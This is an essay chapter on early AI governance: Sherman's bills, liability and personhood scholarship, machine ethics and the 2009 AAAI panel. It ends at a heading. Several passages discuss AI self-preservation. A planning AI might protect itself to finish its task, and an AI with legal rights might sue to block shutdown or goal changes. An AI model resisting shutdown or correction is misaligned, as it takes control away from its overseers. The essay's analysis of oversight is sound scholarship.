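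The committee also argued about who should study such questions. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican from California, feared that panels of social scientists would create a bureaucracy and give "nuts" a platform. Winner, by contrast, had seen ethicists grow too close to the researchers they worked with and raise only trivial issues to avoid offending them. He suggested panels of ordinary citizens, who would hear the evidence and give their own opinions.

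### How AI got into a nanotechnology law

The House Committee on Science amended the bill on May 1. According to its report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Sherman persuaded the committee to add "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that research should address. The committee explained that this included technologies that might create entities more intelligent than the average human.

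Sherman also secured a study of whether nanotechnology needed safety standards or guidelines. Its subjects included self-replicating devices, their release into natural environments, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, encryption, defensive technologies and AI. The first four correspond closely to the Foresight guidelines. A nanotechnology bill would be unlikely to mention encryption unless someone had proposed encrypting the machines' blueprints, so the committee evidently knew of Foresight's rules. It listed AI alongside the subjects those rules covered.

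Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, proposed reserving at least 5 percent of the bill's funding for research on social and ethical implications, or roughly $118 million of the approximately $2.36 billion authorized over three years. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reported that Sherman argued for the proposal by calling nanotechnology "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology." The committee rejected it and accepted only a requirement to report how much agencies spent on such research.

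The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President George W. Bush signed on December 3, 2003, requires the government's nanotechnology program to ensure that researchers consider ethical, legal, environmental and other concerns, including the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The Senate had substituted this clearer wording for "nonhuman intelligence". The clause was still in the law after Congress amended it in 2022.

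The clause is remarkable for a law passed in 2003, but it does not regulate AI. It doesn't require anyone to get a license or stop any work, and it covers AI only where nanotechnology helps to develop it. Sherman and Kurzweil linked the two because they thought engineers might reach human intelligence by reverse engineering the brain, perhaps with nanoscale devices. AI instead advanced mainly through software running on conventional chips. Those chips have parts small enough to count as nanotechnology under some definitions, as Kurzweil had pointed out in his testimony, so one could still argue that the clause applies, though it would be a stretch.

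Government agencies did more with the rest of the provision than with its clause about AI. In 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two university centers for nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona center helped organize a national citizens' forum in 2008, where 74 people at six sites discussed nanotechnology and human enhancement. The forum was close to what Winner had asked for. The House committee had voted down a requirement for citizens' panels, but the final Act listed them among the ways to consult the public. The clause about AI also covered enhancing human intelligence, but the part about superhuman machines seems to have produced no comparable program.

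The Act assigned the safety study to the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, and kept AI on the list of subjects. But the Council's review, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concentrated on health and the environment, where it found too little data and called for more research.

The House committee had wanted a feasibility study of "molecular manufacturing", which Peterson thought possible and many chemists did not. Peterson had wanted physicists to hear both sides of that dispute. In the final Act, Congress asked instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a less controversial subject in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, as they do in ordinary chemistry. The Council did discuss molecular manufacturing, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what it would achieve.

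From then on, regulators mostly dealt with the toxicity of materials. The Environmental Protection Agency asked companies in 2008 to report voluntarily on the nanoscale materials they made, and made one-time reports compulsory in 2017. Peterson was therefore right that voluntary rules could become requirements, but this happened with particles that companies were selling. Nobody was selling replicators, and no agency had a practical reason to make Foresight's rules about them compulsory.

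Colvin's priorities were reasonable in 2003, because small particles might harm people immediately, while self-replicating machines might never exist. But a program that always addresses the nearest danger first will keep postponing work on distant ones, even if the law mentions them.

### Sherman's plan to pause

Sherman kept returning to the subject. In *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), a speech to a healthcare conference that December, he set out what he wanted society to do. His office posted a text that he updated in October 2013, so the wording may differ from what the audience heard. At least one footnote was added after the speech, since it cites a 2008 article.

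In the posted text, Sherman drew a lesson from nuclear technology. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the bomb in August 1939, and the United States used it six years later, before the world had seen nuclear power or nuclear medicine. Sherman expected AI and genetic engineering to bring large benefits first and danger decades later. He thought people could therefore benefit from useful supercomputers without creating a new level of intelligence, and then "pause and decide" whether they wanted to create "a new intelligent species or two".

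This gives people time, but it also makes the pause harder to carry out. The world could consider nuclear weapons before anyone depended on nuclear power, but by the time Sherman's pause began, companies, patients and armies would have relied on AI for years, and each would want the next version. De Garis's plan had the same weakness. Sherman also needed a way to tell a very useful computer from a new species, and did not explain who would decide.

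He argued that a machine could be intelligent without being "ambitious", by which he meant wanting to survive and trying to change the world to ensure its survival. His washing machine, unlike his pet mouse, did not care whether he turned it off. Evolution had made living things ambitious because those that did not try to survive had died out. Computers had not evolved this way, so he urged DARPA to build systems that were as useful as possible but lacked ambition.

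Sherman drew a useful distinction between intelligence and ambition, and he was right that a machine can have the first without the second. But a washing machine is safe partly because it can't make plans. A machine that can plan, such as Goertzel's Nanny, might protect itself in order to finish its task, even if it has no instinct for survival.

The posted speech also misreports the hearing. Sherman wrote that the expert witnesses had agreed that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Only two of the four had given an answer close to that. Colvin had said 45 years, and Winner had declined to predict.

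Congressman Brad Sherman's latest proposal is a bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. His office's announcement describes a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, with grants for outside research. Researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and ways to prevent these traits. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The announcement does not include a bill number, and there is no sign that Congress has passed the bill.

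The bill keeps the speech's concern with ambition but drops its most distinctive part. Sherman's office now considers any future pause unlikely, and notes that the six-month pause Elon Musk and others requested in 2023 never happened. It asks for "a few million" dollars to study the danger while companies continue their work. The office also complains that the AI industry's safety research concentrates on short-term, moderate harms such as risks to privacy. Nanotechnology policy developed similarly after 2003, despite the clause Sherman helped put into the law.

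### How well the model fits AI

AI and nanotechnology both have peaceful and military uses, and both might copy themselves. Software can do so more easily, since it needs only a computer to run on. Sherman's bill includes self-replication among the things to monitor, which is the part of the Foresight approach that applies most directly to AI. But a sufficiently capable AI could be dangerous without copying itself, unlike grey goo, which is dangerous because of how many copies it makes.

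Writing rules before the technology exists is harder for AI than for nanotechnology. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a later Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, describes a "design-ahead" window for nanotechnology, an idea from Drexler. Engineers will probably be able to simulate an advanced nanomachine well before they can build one, and could use that time to design defenses. The simulated nanomachine can't do physical damage, but a complete simulation of an AI is itself an AI, so running it to see whether it is dangerous creates the danger.

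Even good designs may not be adopted. Peterson and colleagues argue that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies haven't adopted them because they would have to rebuild an enormous amount of existing software. Peterson and colleagues also expect that after a major attack, frightened organizations will spend more on familiar methods that do not work, because those count as best practice. Foresight's original guidelines relied on developers to adopt rules early, before they had so much to replace.

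Inspection is difficult for both technologies, for different reasons. Satellites can help find a nuclear weapons program, but a dangerous nanotechnology or biotechnology project might need only a small laboratory and a few people. Peterson and colleagues think detecting such a project would require something close to a pervasive surveillance state. They point to the illegal drug trade, which survives on a huge scale despite decades of policing.

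They prefer a decentralized network of automatic monitors that would reveal information to humans only when it met criteria everyone had agreed on in advance. The monitors would watch one another as well as everyone else, and could act against any that malfunctioned. Drexler had called such a defense an "active shield" in 1986. The network would serve some of the same functions as Goertzel's Nanny without putting one machine in charge. Its builders would have to publish the design and all switch it on at the same time, so that no country gained an advantage. They would also need computers far more secure than today's, since anyone who broke into the network could turn it into a weapon.

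An inspector could examine the physical equipment in a nanotechnology laboratory. An AI program is a file that someone can copy without leaving the building, and reading it may not reveal what it will do. Developers currently need large computing centers to train the most capable systems, and inspectors can find these more easily than a small laboratory. After training, a copy needs far less hardware to run and may fit on a pocket-sized device, which makes it harder to find.

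## What did legal scholars propose before 2014?

Foresight's guidelines suggested cheaper insurance for companies that followed them, but did not settle who should pay if a machine hurt someone. Legal scholars had been discussing that question about AI since at least 1981. Most considered ordinary accidents and bad deals, and tried to extend existing law to cover them. John McGinnis and Grant Wilson, who wrote shortly before 2014, were unusual in considering AI that could endanger everyone, but disagreed about whether a treaty could help.

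### Could a machine be a legal person?

Lehman-Wilzig (1981), in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, sorted the harm AI might do into four categories and looked for existing law that could cover it, including the rules on defective products, dangerous animals, slaves, children and agents. These rules differ mainly in how much blame stays with the owner.

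The Future of Life Institute has illustrated the rule for animals with a farmer whose pet wolf kills two of his neighbor's chickens. The farmer must pay even if the wolf had always been tame, because wolves are dangerous by nature. This is *strict liability*, which means that the victim does not have to prove carelessness. A dog's owner, under the traditional rule, is strictly liable only if he knew that the dog was dangerous. A court that used this analogy would have to decide whether a particular AI was more like a wolf or a dog. The AI could be more like a wolf even if it had behaved well in every test so far.

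Solum (1992) asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* whether the law could treat an AI as a legal person. A legal person is anything that has legal rights and duties, usually including the right to own property and to sue. It does not have to be human. Corporations are legal persons, admiralty courts could find a ship "guilty", and a court in an Indian case appointed a lawyer to represent a family idol in a dispute over its custody.

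Solum's first test case was an AI serving as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined the AI taking over the job in three stages. At first, a program invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Later, the program invests better than people do, so those who set up trusts tell the trustee to follow its advice, and one human can look after tens of thousands of trusts. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the fee and avoid the risk of embezzlement.

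A trustee who mismanages a trust's money must pay for the loss, and an AI has no money. Solum answered that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and a court cannot jail a program. Solum replied that if punishment is meant to deter theft, nobody needs to punish a system that cannot steal. In a footnote, he admitted that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information from other AIs. His reply therefore works only for simple programs, not for the kind of machine that the AI-risk organizations feared.

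A trustee also needs judgment. Solum borrowed an example from a standard legal reference work, in which a trustee has instructions to buy Imperial Russian bonds and a revolution then makes them worthless. A program might keep buying them at bargain prices. Trustees may also have to be fair to beneficiaries with competing interests, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. A trust could call in a human for such cases, but Solum found no American category of trustee qualified only for easy trusts. Under existing law, then, an AI would need fairly general competence. He was open to a more limited kind of trusteeship if the trust could still respond to an unexpected lawsuit.

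In Solum's second test case, an AI argues in court that the constitutional amendment abolishing slavery forbids anyone to own it. Solum noted that a program could easily print such a demand, so the court would have to decide whether the AI meant it. The owner's lawyer might argue that the machine has no soul, consciousness, feelings or free will, and only imitates a being that has them. Solum thought the argument about souls could not settle the case, because courts should give reasons that people of different religions can accept. He expected jurors to judge consciousness from their own experience. If the AIs they met every day behaved in ways that only conscious beings had behaved before, they would tend to believe an AI that testified it was conscious.

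This prediction about juries is plausible, but the jurors could easily be wrong. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a model's fluent account of its own feelings is weaker evidence that it has them than the same words from a person would be.

Solum also mentioned the fear that AIs with legal rights would be smarter than humans, effectively immortal, and "might take over". He called this argument "paranoid" and found it hard to take seriously. If the danger was real, he wrote, people should not create such machines. That amounts to relinquishment, and he suggested no legal means of bringing it about. He also did not discuss how legal rights could make an AI harder to control. An AI that owned property could pay for computers and staff, and one that nobody owned could ask a court to stop people from switching it off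 or changing its goals.

### Who pays if nobody could foresee the harm?

Solum considered a single program serving as a trustee. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996), a San Francisco lawyer and former federal prosecutor, expected harm to come from many interacting programs, with no single one at fault. He thought ordinary tort law would be unable to handle such cases.

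Someone who sues over an injury usually has to prove two kinds of causation. The defendant's act must be a *cause in fact*, meaning one of the events that led to the injury. It must also be a *proximate cause*, which depends largely on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. If a contractor builds a weak foundation and an earthquake shakes a brick loose onto a pedestrian, the contractor may have to pay, but only if the court thinks he should have expected earthquakes.

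Courts had already relaxed the first requirement slightly. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, California's Supreme Court let people harmed by the drug DES claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which manufacturer's pills had harmed them. A manufacturer could still avoid liability by proving that its pills were not responsible. The approach also relied on the pills being interchangeable, unlike programs that do different jobs.

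Karnow's example was Alef, an imaginary system for air traffic control. Aircraft manufacturers, radar manufacturers, pilots and controllers would all write parts of it, and some of its parts would write others. Alef might detect that collision warnings go off long before a collision is likely, start ignoring them, and send an aircraft too close to a mountain. People could make a rule against this afterward, but they would not have known beforehand that they needed it. If they forbade everything that might go wrong, Alef could no longer do its job.

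Suppose the resulting crash costs $200 million (an invented figure). The passengers' families sue the aircraft manufacturer, the radar company and the authority that runs Alef. Each shows that its software worked as designed and that nobody could have foreseen this combination. If the court agrees, the families get nothing. Suing Alef wouldn't help either, because a program has no money, and the collection of programs that made the decision may no longer exist.

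Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" that would pay for accidents caused by programs it had certified. Developers would submit their programs for testing, and the Registry would charge a premium based on each program's estimated risk. Premiums would be higher for more intelligent programs, which could act in more settings. The Registry would then insert an encrypted certificate into each program. Airlines, hotels and other organizations would admit only certified programs to their systems, so developers would have to join even if no law required it. After an accident, the Registry would pay if a certified program was a cause in fact, regardless of who was at fault or what anyone could have foreseen.

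If Alef contains 20,000 certified programs and the Registry expects one such crash every ten years, the Registry needs $20 million a year, or an average of $1,000 per program, plus its own costs. The developers pay this in advance and presumably pass it on to airlines and passengers. Karnow thought the Registry might cap its payment for each event. If the cap were $50 million, the families would lose the other $150 million unless they won it in court. Ordinary liability insurance would not help them, since it pays only when the insured company is legally responsible.

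Karnow saw several gaps in the scheme. If Alef diverted electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running, the scheme might not cover the residents. A program that rewrote itself might no longer match its certificate, so he suggested attaching the certificate to the messages that programs send one another. The whole scheme depends on whether testers can estimate the risk of such programs at all, a question he left to engineers. Insurers need accidents to be frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for, and an accident in which an AI killed most of humanity would be neither.

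### Should the user answer for the program?

In their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White developed the simpler idea of holding whoever uses a program responsible for what it does.

In agency law, a principal who authorizes an agent to act for him must honor what the agent agrees to within that authority. Chopra and White wanted to treat a program as the agent of the person or company that operates it. A shop that lets a program set prices and accept orders would have to honor its sales, even those no employee had seen. If the program offered a $2,000 laptop for $2, the shop could probably refuse, because no reasonable customer would believe it had authorized that price. If the program sold the laptop for $1,600, the customer could keep it. The program would not have to be a legal person, just as Roman slaves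 were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters.

Agency law can also make employers pay for injuries that employees cause at work. If courts extended this to programs, the families in the Alef case could sue the authority that ran the system without having to find a careless programmer. They would still need to show that Alef did something wrongful, and a court would need a standard of reasonable conduct for programs. The approach works best when one solvent organization clearly operates the program, and it helps much less if the program has copied itself onto other people's computers.

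In *Open Robotics* (2011), the law professor Ryan Calo worried about too much liability for manufacturers of robots that, like personal computers, let their owners install other people's software and add new parts. Bad software on a computer usually destroys data, and courts seldom make the computer's manufacturer pay for that, but bad software on a robot can injure someone. Calo feared that manufacturers would protect themselves by selling closed robots with only a few functions, and that the United States would fall behind countries where people sue less.

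He therefore proposed selective immunity. Manufacturers of open robots would not be liable for what users did with them, much as American federal law protected gun manufacturers and websites. Robot manufacturers would still be liable for defects they caused, such as a faulty brake.

This would leave the victim to sue the user or the developer of the added software, either of whom might have no money. It would also require courts to separate the robot from what people have done to it, and Karnow had argued that courts often could not separate causes in this way. Calo did not want to leave everything to the market, and in 2014 he proposed a new federal agency to deal with the experiences and harms that robots create (cited in Cofone 2018).

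### Could anyone verify a ban?

None of these schemes would stop someone from building a dangerous machine. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis argued against bans and treaties because compliance would be hard to verify. A ban in a single country would fail for the reason Vinge had given, so it would have to be worldwide, and governments would keep a worldwide ban only if they could check that their rivals were keeping it too. According to the summary on LessWrong, McGinnis thought that people could do AGI research in a garage, whereas a nuclear weapons program needs a lot of infrastructure. A government that suspected its rivals of secretly developing a powerful military technology would have a strong reason to do the same.

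His alternative, government funding for safe AI, resembles the build-it-first plan with public money. A funding agency would not have to search private premises, but it would have to recognize a promising safe design, and in 2010 even specialists disagreed about what one would look like. Grants also would not slow developers who didn't apply for them, so the safe projects would have to finish first. According to LessWrong, Kaushal and Nolan made a similar case in 2015 and suggested that governments fund projects that met particular criteria, possibly through an "AI Manhattan Project".

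Wilson proposed the kind of agreement that McGinnis thought hopeless. He worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group, and his article *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) dealt with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together. He found that existing international law did little to control their worst risks, and wanted a treaty based on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a grave danger is no reason to delay action. The treaty would set up a body of experts to advise member states, and provide for laboratory safeguards, binding rules for scientists and oversight of publications that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

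McGinnis and Wilson wanted to prevent different things. McGinnis worried about rivals who would cheat for military advantage. Against such rivals, a treaty that 95 percent of laboratories obey may be worse than none, because it holds back everyone except the cheats. Many of Wilson's safeguards would work on careless people who had nothing to hide. If each laboratory is equally likely to have an accident, a treaty that makes 95 percent of them safe prevents 95 percent of the accidents, even if inspectors never catch a cheat.

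That benefit is large if accidents are survivable, but much smaller if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy humanity and somebody outside the treaty is likely to build it. McGinnis therefore argued more convincingly against relying on a permanent ban, and Wilson for having rules in the years before anyone could build such a machine.

The most capable AI has come from companies that train it in large computing centers, not from people working in garages.

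### Certificates and lawsuits

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a practicing attorney, thought effective regulation was possible, partly because large corporations were doing more and more of the work on AI. He also described difficulties that McGinnis would have recognized. People can develop AI with little equipment, in many different places, from components that nobody designed to work together, and outsiders may be unable to see a finished system's dangerous features. Regulators would also need to define AI, and the leading textbook gave eight definitions.

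Under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act, legislators would set the goals, a new agency of specialists would write the standards and certify AI systems, and courts would decide who was responsible after an accident. Companies could sell uncertified AI but would face strict liability for any harm it caused. Companies with certified systems would have limited liability, and victims would have to prove negligence. Hibbard's licensing plan was harsher because it would have banned unlicensed machines above his threshold.

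The Alef crash would turn out differently under each of these rules.

| Rule | Who pays | What the families must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Whoever was careless, if anyone was | Carelessness that foreseeably led to this kind of harm |
| Agency law, extended to injuries | The authority that operates Alef | Wrongful conduct by a program doing its job |
| Karnow's Registry | The Registry, up to any limit | That a certified program was a cause in fact |
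| Scherer's Act, Alef certified | A negligent designer, manufacturer or operator | Negligence |
| Scherer's Act, Alef uncertified | Those who made or operated Alef | That Alef caused the harm |

Under Scherer's plan, certification therefore leaves the families in a worse position after an accident, but it is meant to make accidents less common. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the agency can tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

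The threat of paying damages also deters a company less when the damage would far exceed its wealth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million, one hundredth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but it would not help with an accident that left nobody alive to sue. Scherer himself warned that rules applied after the harm might be ineffective against a catastrophic risk.

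The people Scherer thanked for comments on drafts of the article included Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until 2015, and Daniel Dewey, a former researcher at FHI. People from the AI-risk organizations had therefore made contact with a lawyer designing AI regulation by 2016, but this doesn't show that either man agreed with the plan, or that their organizations had taken much interest in liability law before 2014. Scherer still found a "dearth" of legal scholarship on how to regulate AI, three and a half decades after Lehman-Wilzig's article.

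### Liability and personhood in 2026

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the problem of proof that Karnow had described. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken certain duties, a court could also have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

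The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim has to show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but this exemption is much narrower than the immunity Calo wanted for robot manufacturers.

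Americans harmed by AI still rely mainly on ordinary state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenager who had used its product. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, closely resembled Scherer's plan. It would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year.

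Private companies have built something closer to the Turing Registry. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, has AI agents audited against a safety standard and offers insurance for them. But most organizations do not refuse to deal with uncertified agents, and Karnow had counted on that refusal to make developers join.

The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused, but the Commission never proposed such a status. Some American states have since ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, whose laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. Liebman (2026) examined the history of the first of these "nonpersonhood" statutes and argued that they show how indeterminate and political the concept of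 a person is. The laws would keep Solum's AI from serving as a trustee in its own right, however competent it was, but they don't settle which human or company should pay for the harm an AI causes.

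## What oversight did machine ethicists ask for?

Legal scholars mostly asked who should pay after a machine had hurt someone. Machine ethicists, a group of philosophers and computer scientists who held their first international symposium in 2005, hoped to build machines that would behave well. They wrote far more about a machine's reasoning than about the people who should supervise it. Some also wanted supervision, and one of their critics proposed a much stricter kind.

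### Four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor gave the field its standard vocabulary in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated it a year later:

- An *ethical impact agent* simply affects people for good or ill. Robot jockeys in Qatar's camel races, for example, reduced the demand for slave boys to ride the camels.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or honesty built into its design. A cash machine checks the customer's balance, and a plane warns its pilots when they are near the ground.
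- An *explicit ethical agent* works out what to do from general ethical principles, much as a chess program works out a move.
- A *full ethical agent*, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents. He did not think such a machine needed to be conscious, since a chess program plays well without consciousness. He wanted to test robots by comparing their decisions with those of good human judges and examining the reasons the robots gave.

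Moor also pointed out that machines should not make every decision they can make well. A robot might be very competent at choosing a woman's next meal, but she would probably prefer to choose it herself. After a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, however, a robot might distribute aid more fairly than the officials did. Someone therefore has to decide which decisions to hand over to machines, and Moor did not say who.

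People must oversee a machine, however well it reasons. Anderson and Anderson, in the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*, distinguished ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them and remain responsible for that use. Asaro (2006) had divided "robot ethics" into three parts: the ethical systems inside robots, the conduct of people who design and use robots, and the way people treat robots. The distinction between machine and human ethics matters most when a machine's built-in ethics fails, because someone must then notice and be able to stop the machine. Several governments drafted codes for robot makers, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey campaigned against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Both efforts were attempts to control people, and would have made sense even if no machine ever learned any ethics.

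### A robot that reminds people to take their medicine

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built what they believed was the first robot to act on an ethical principle. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) described how it worked. The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, had to remind a patient to take a medicine and decide whether to tell the doctor if the patient refused. Its three duties, which could conflict, were to help the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent harm, and to respect the patient's right to decide.

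The Andersons gave a learning program examples in which ethicists agreed on the right answer, and the program worked out a rule that fitted them. Under this rule, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The doctor entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, and similar figures for the benefit. The robot would email the doctor fairly soon if a missed dose of insulin could become dangerous within hours, but would mostly leave the patient alone if a missed vitamin would do almost no harm.

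Nao decides how to balance the three duties, but the doctor has already made much of the moral judgment by supplying figures for how bad the harm would be.

The Andersons wrote that machines should not make any autonomous decisions where ethicists disagreed about the right behavior. They thought this limit would leave plenty of useful work, because most robots do a particular job, and ethicists agree about most of the situations that arise in it. The World Economic Forum's *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016) repeated the limit and warned of a backlash if people ignored it.

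This rule would exclude machines from some important decisions, but the Andersons named no institution to consult the ethicists, decide how many dissenters would break a consensus, or withdraw a machine if opinion changed. They also did not explain why the public should accept the ethicists' verdict. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, researchers at Hokkaido University in Japan, had suggested that machines should instead search the web for what ordinary people considered acceptable.

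If this limit applied to AGI, it would forbid letting the machine act on its own, because a machine that can do most kinds of thinking will constantly face questions on which ethicists disagree. The Andersons were writing about robots with narrow jobs and did not draw this conclusion. They had earlier presented machine ethics as a more realistic answer to Joy's fears than relinquishment, but their rule, taken literally, would require relinquishing autonomous AGI.

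Susan Anderson also suggested starting with programs that only advise people. Others in the field, including the computer scientist Bruce McLaren, were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions themselves. When a program only advises, a human still makes the decision, as in the early stage of Solum's trustee example.

### Monitoring, and a committee to coordinate it

Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote the field's best-known book, *Moral Machines* (2009). They distinguished "operational morality", in which designers foresee the situations a machine will meet and build in the right responses, from "functional morality", in which the machine can assess a situation itself. They expected machines to need a mix of preset rules and learning from experience.

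Wallach and Allen predicted that a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe within a few years. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) noted in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that automated trading contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. The market recovered most of its losses the same day, so the crash supports Wallach and Allen's worry about unsupervised machines more than their prediction of a catastrophe.

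Their last chapter covered policy and liability. They borrowed an example from Peter Norvig of Google, who imagined computers driving half the cars in the United States and annual road deaths falling from about 42,000 to 31,000. The manufacturers would have saved about 11,000 lives a year, but they might face thousands of lawsuits over the deaths that still occurred. A liability rule can thus discourage manufacturers from building machines that make people safer. Karnow's registry would have helped, since it would have paid victims regardless of fault.

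Wallach later called for more monitoring and oversight of the robotics and AI industry. He wanted someone to check that each new system had people clearly responsible for it, and to warn when a technology was about to cross a dangerous threshold. Superintelligence was not his main concern. An introduction to machine morality in *Philosophy Now* described the task for the foreseeable future as keeping autonomous systems safe and making their actions reflect human values. Allen was skeptical of the singularity in the National Humanities Center's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011).

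Wallach developed the idea of monitoring with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In 2013 they proposed a "governance coordinating committee" for each major emerging technology, which they compared to the conductor of an orchestra. It would have five main tasks:

1. Collect information about the technology and everyone trying to govern it.
2. Watch for new risks and give early warning of them.
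3. Compare existing laws, codes and programs to find gaps and contradictions.
4. Bring companies, officials, scientists and public interest groups together.
5. Publish recommendations.

The committee could not make binding rules, punish anyone or stop a project. Marchant and Wallach preferred it to a new regulator because technology changes faster than law, which Marchant called the "pacing problem". For example, 14 years passed between the nanotechnology act and compulsory reports on nanoscale materials. Marchant and Wallach also thought that a technology like AI falls under too many agencies for any one to manage. A committee could change its advice in weeks and use "soft law", codes and guidelines that set expectations but that courts cannot enforce.

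A coordinating committee helps when several organizations want to act but get in one another's way. It helps much less when a company gains from ignoring everyone else, because the committee can only report it. Funding is also a problem because companies that paid for the committee might influence it, and politicians could cut off public funds.

The proposal attracted some sympathy even from people wary of regulation. *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), a review of Wallach's later book, agreed that emerging technologies needed better "soft governance" but disagreed with his wish to slow them down. The reviewer found his questions more satisfying than his answers. The coordinating committee remained a proposal, though by then Wallach was co-chair of a World Economic Forum council on technology, values and policy, according to the Carnegie Council's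 *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

### The computing profession's panel

By then, AI researchers had themselves considered whether their field needed guidelines. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on long-term AI futures. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Under AAAI's terms of reference, the panel would consider the value of research guidelines and of policies that might constrain the behavior of autonomous systems.

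The panel had 25 members, and 19 of them met on February 21 and 22, 2009, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. Most members were prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The panel included no one from the Singularity Institute or FHI, and it did not include Moor, the Andersons, Wallach or Allen. Wallach and Allen posted the membership on their blog in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). One member, Diana Spears, had studied how to verify that learning agents would keep behaving properly.

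In August 2009, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, summarized the results in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and drawing attention to nearer problems. It also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely the different versions were.

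These recommendations are in tension. It was premature to assure the public that the chance of an intelligence explosion was low if researchers still needed to work out what one was and how likely it might be. The interim report gave little argument for the panel's confidence beyond AI's slow progress, which it said researchers found somewhat disappointing.

The other two groups were more specific. One recommended research on privacy, machines that could explain their reasoning, and smooth handovers between automatic and human control. It also warned of malicious software that might learn about people over a long time and then secretly act against them. The other considered who would be liable when an autonomous system gave bad medical advice or chose the wrong target for a weapon, and whether machines should display feelings they did not have.

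The panel met at Asilomar, the California conference center where biologists had agreed on limits to their genetic experiments in 1975. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism but stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium on a technique that had just begun to work, whereas AI was improving gradually. Their interim report proposed no rules for researchers.

Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He wrote that about five years after the panel met, many researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the project of the same name back to the panel. The project commissions periodic reports on AI and society, and it can advise researchers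 but has no authority over their work.

### Why Yampolskiy rejected machine ethics

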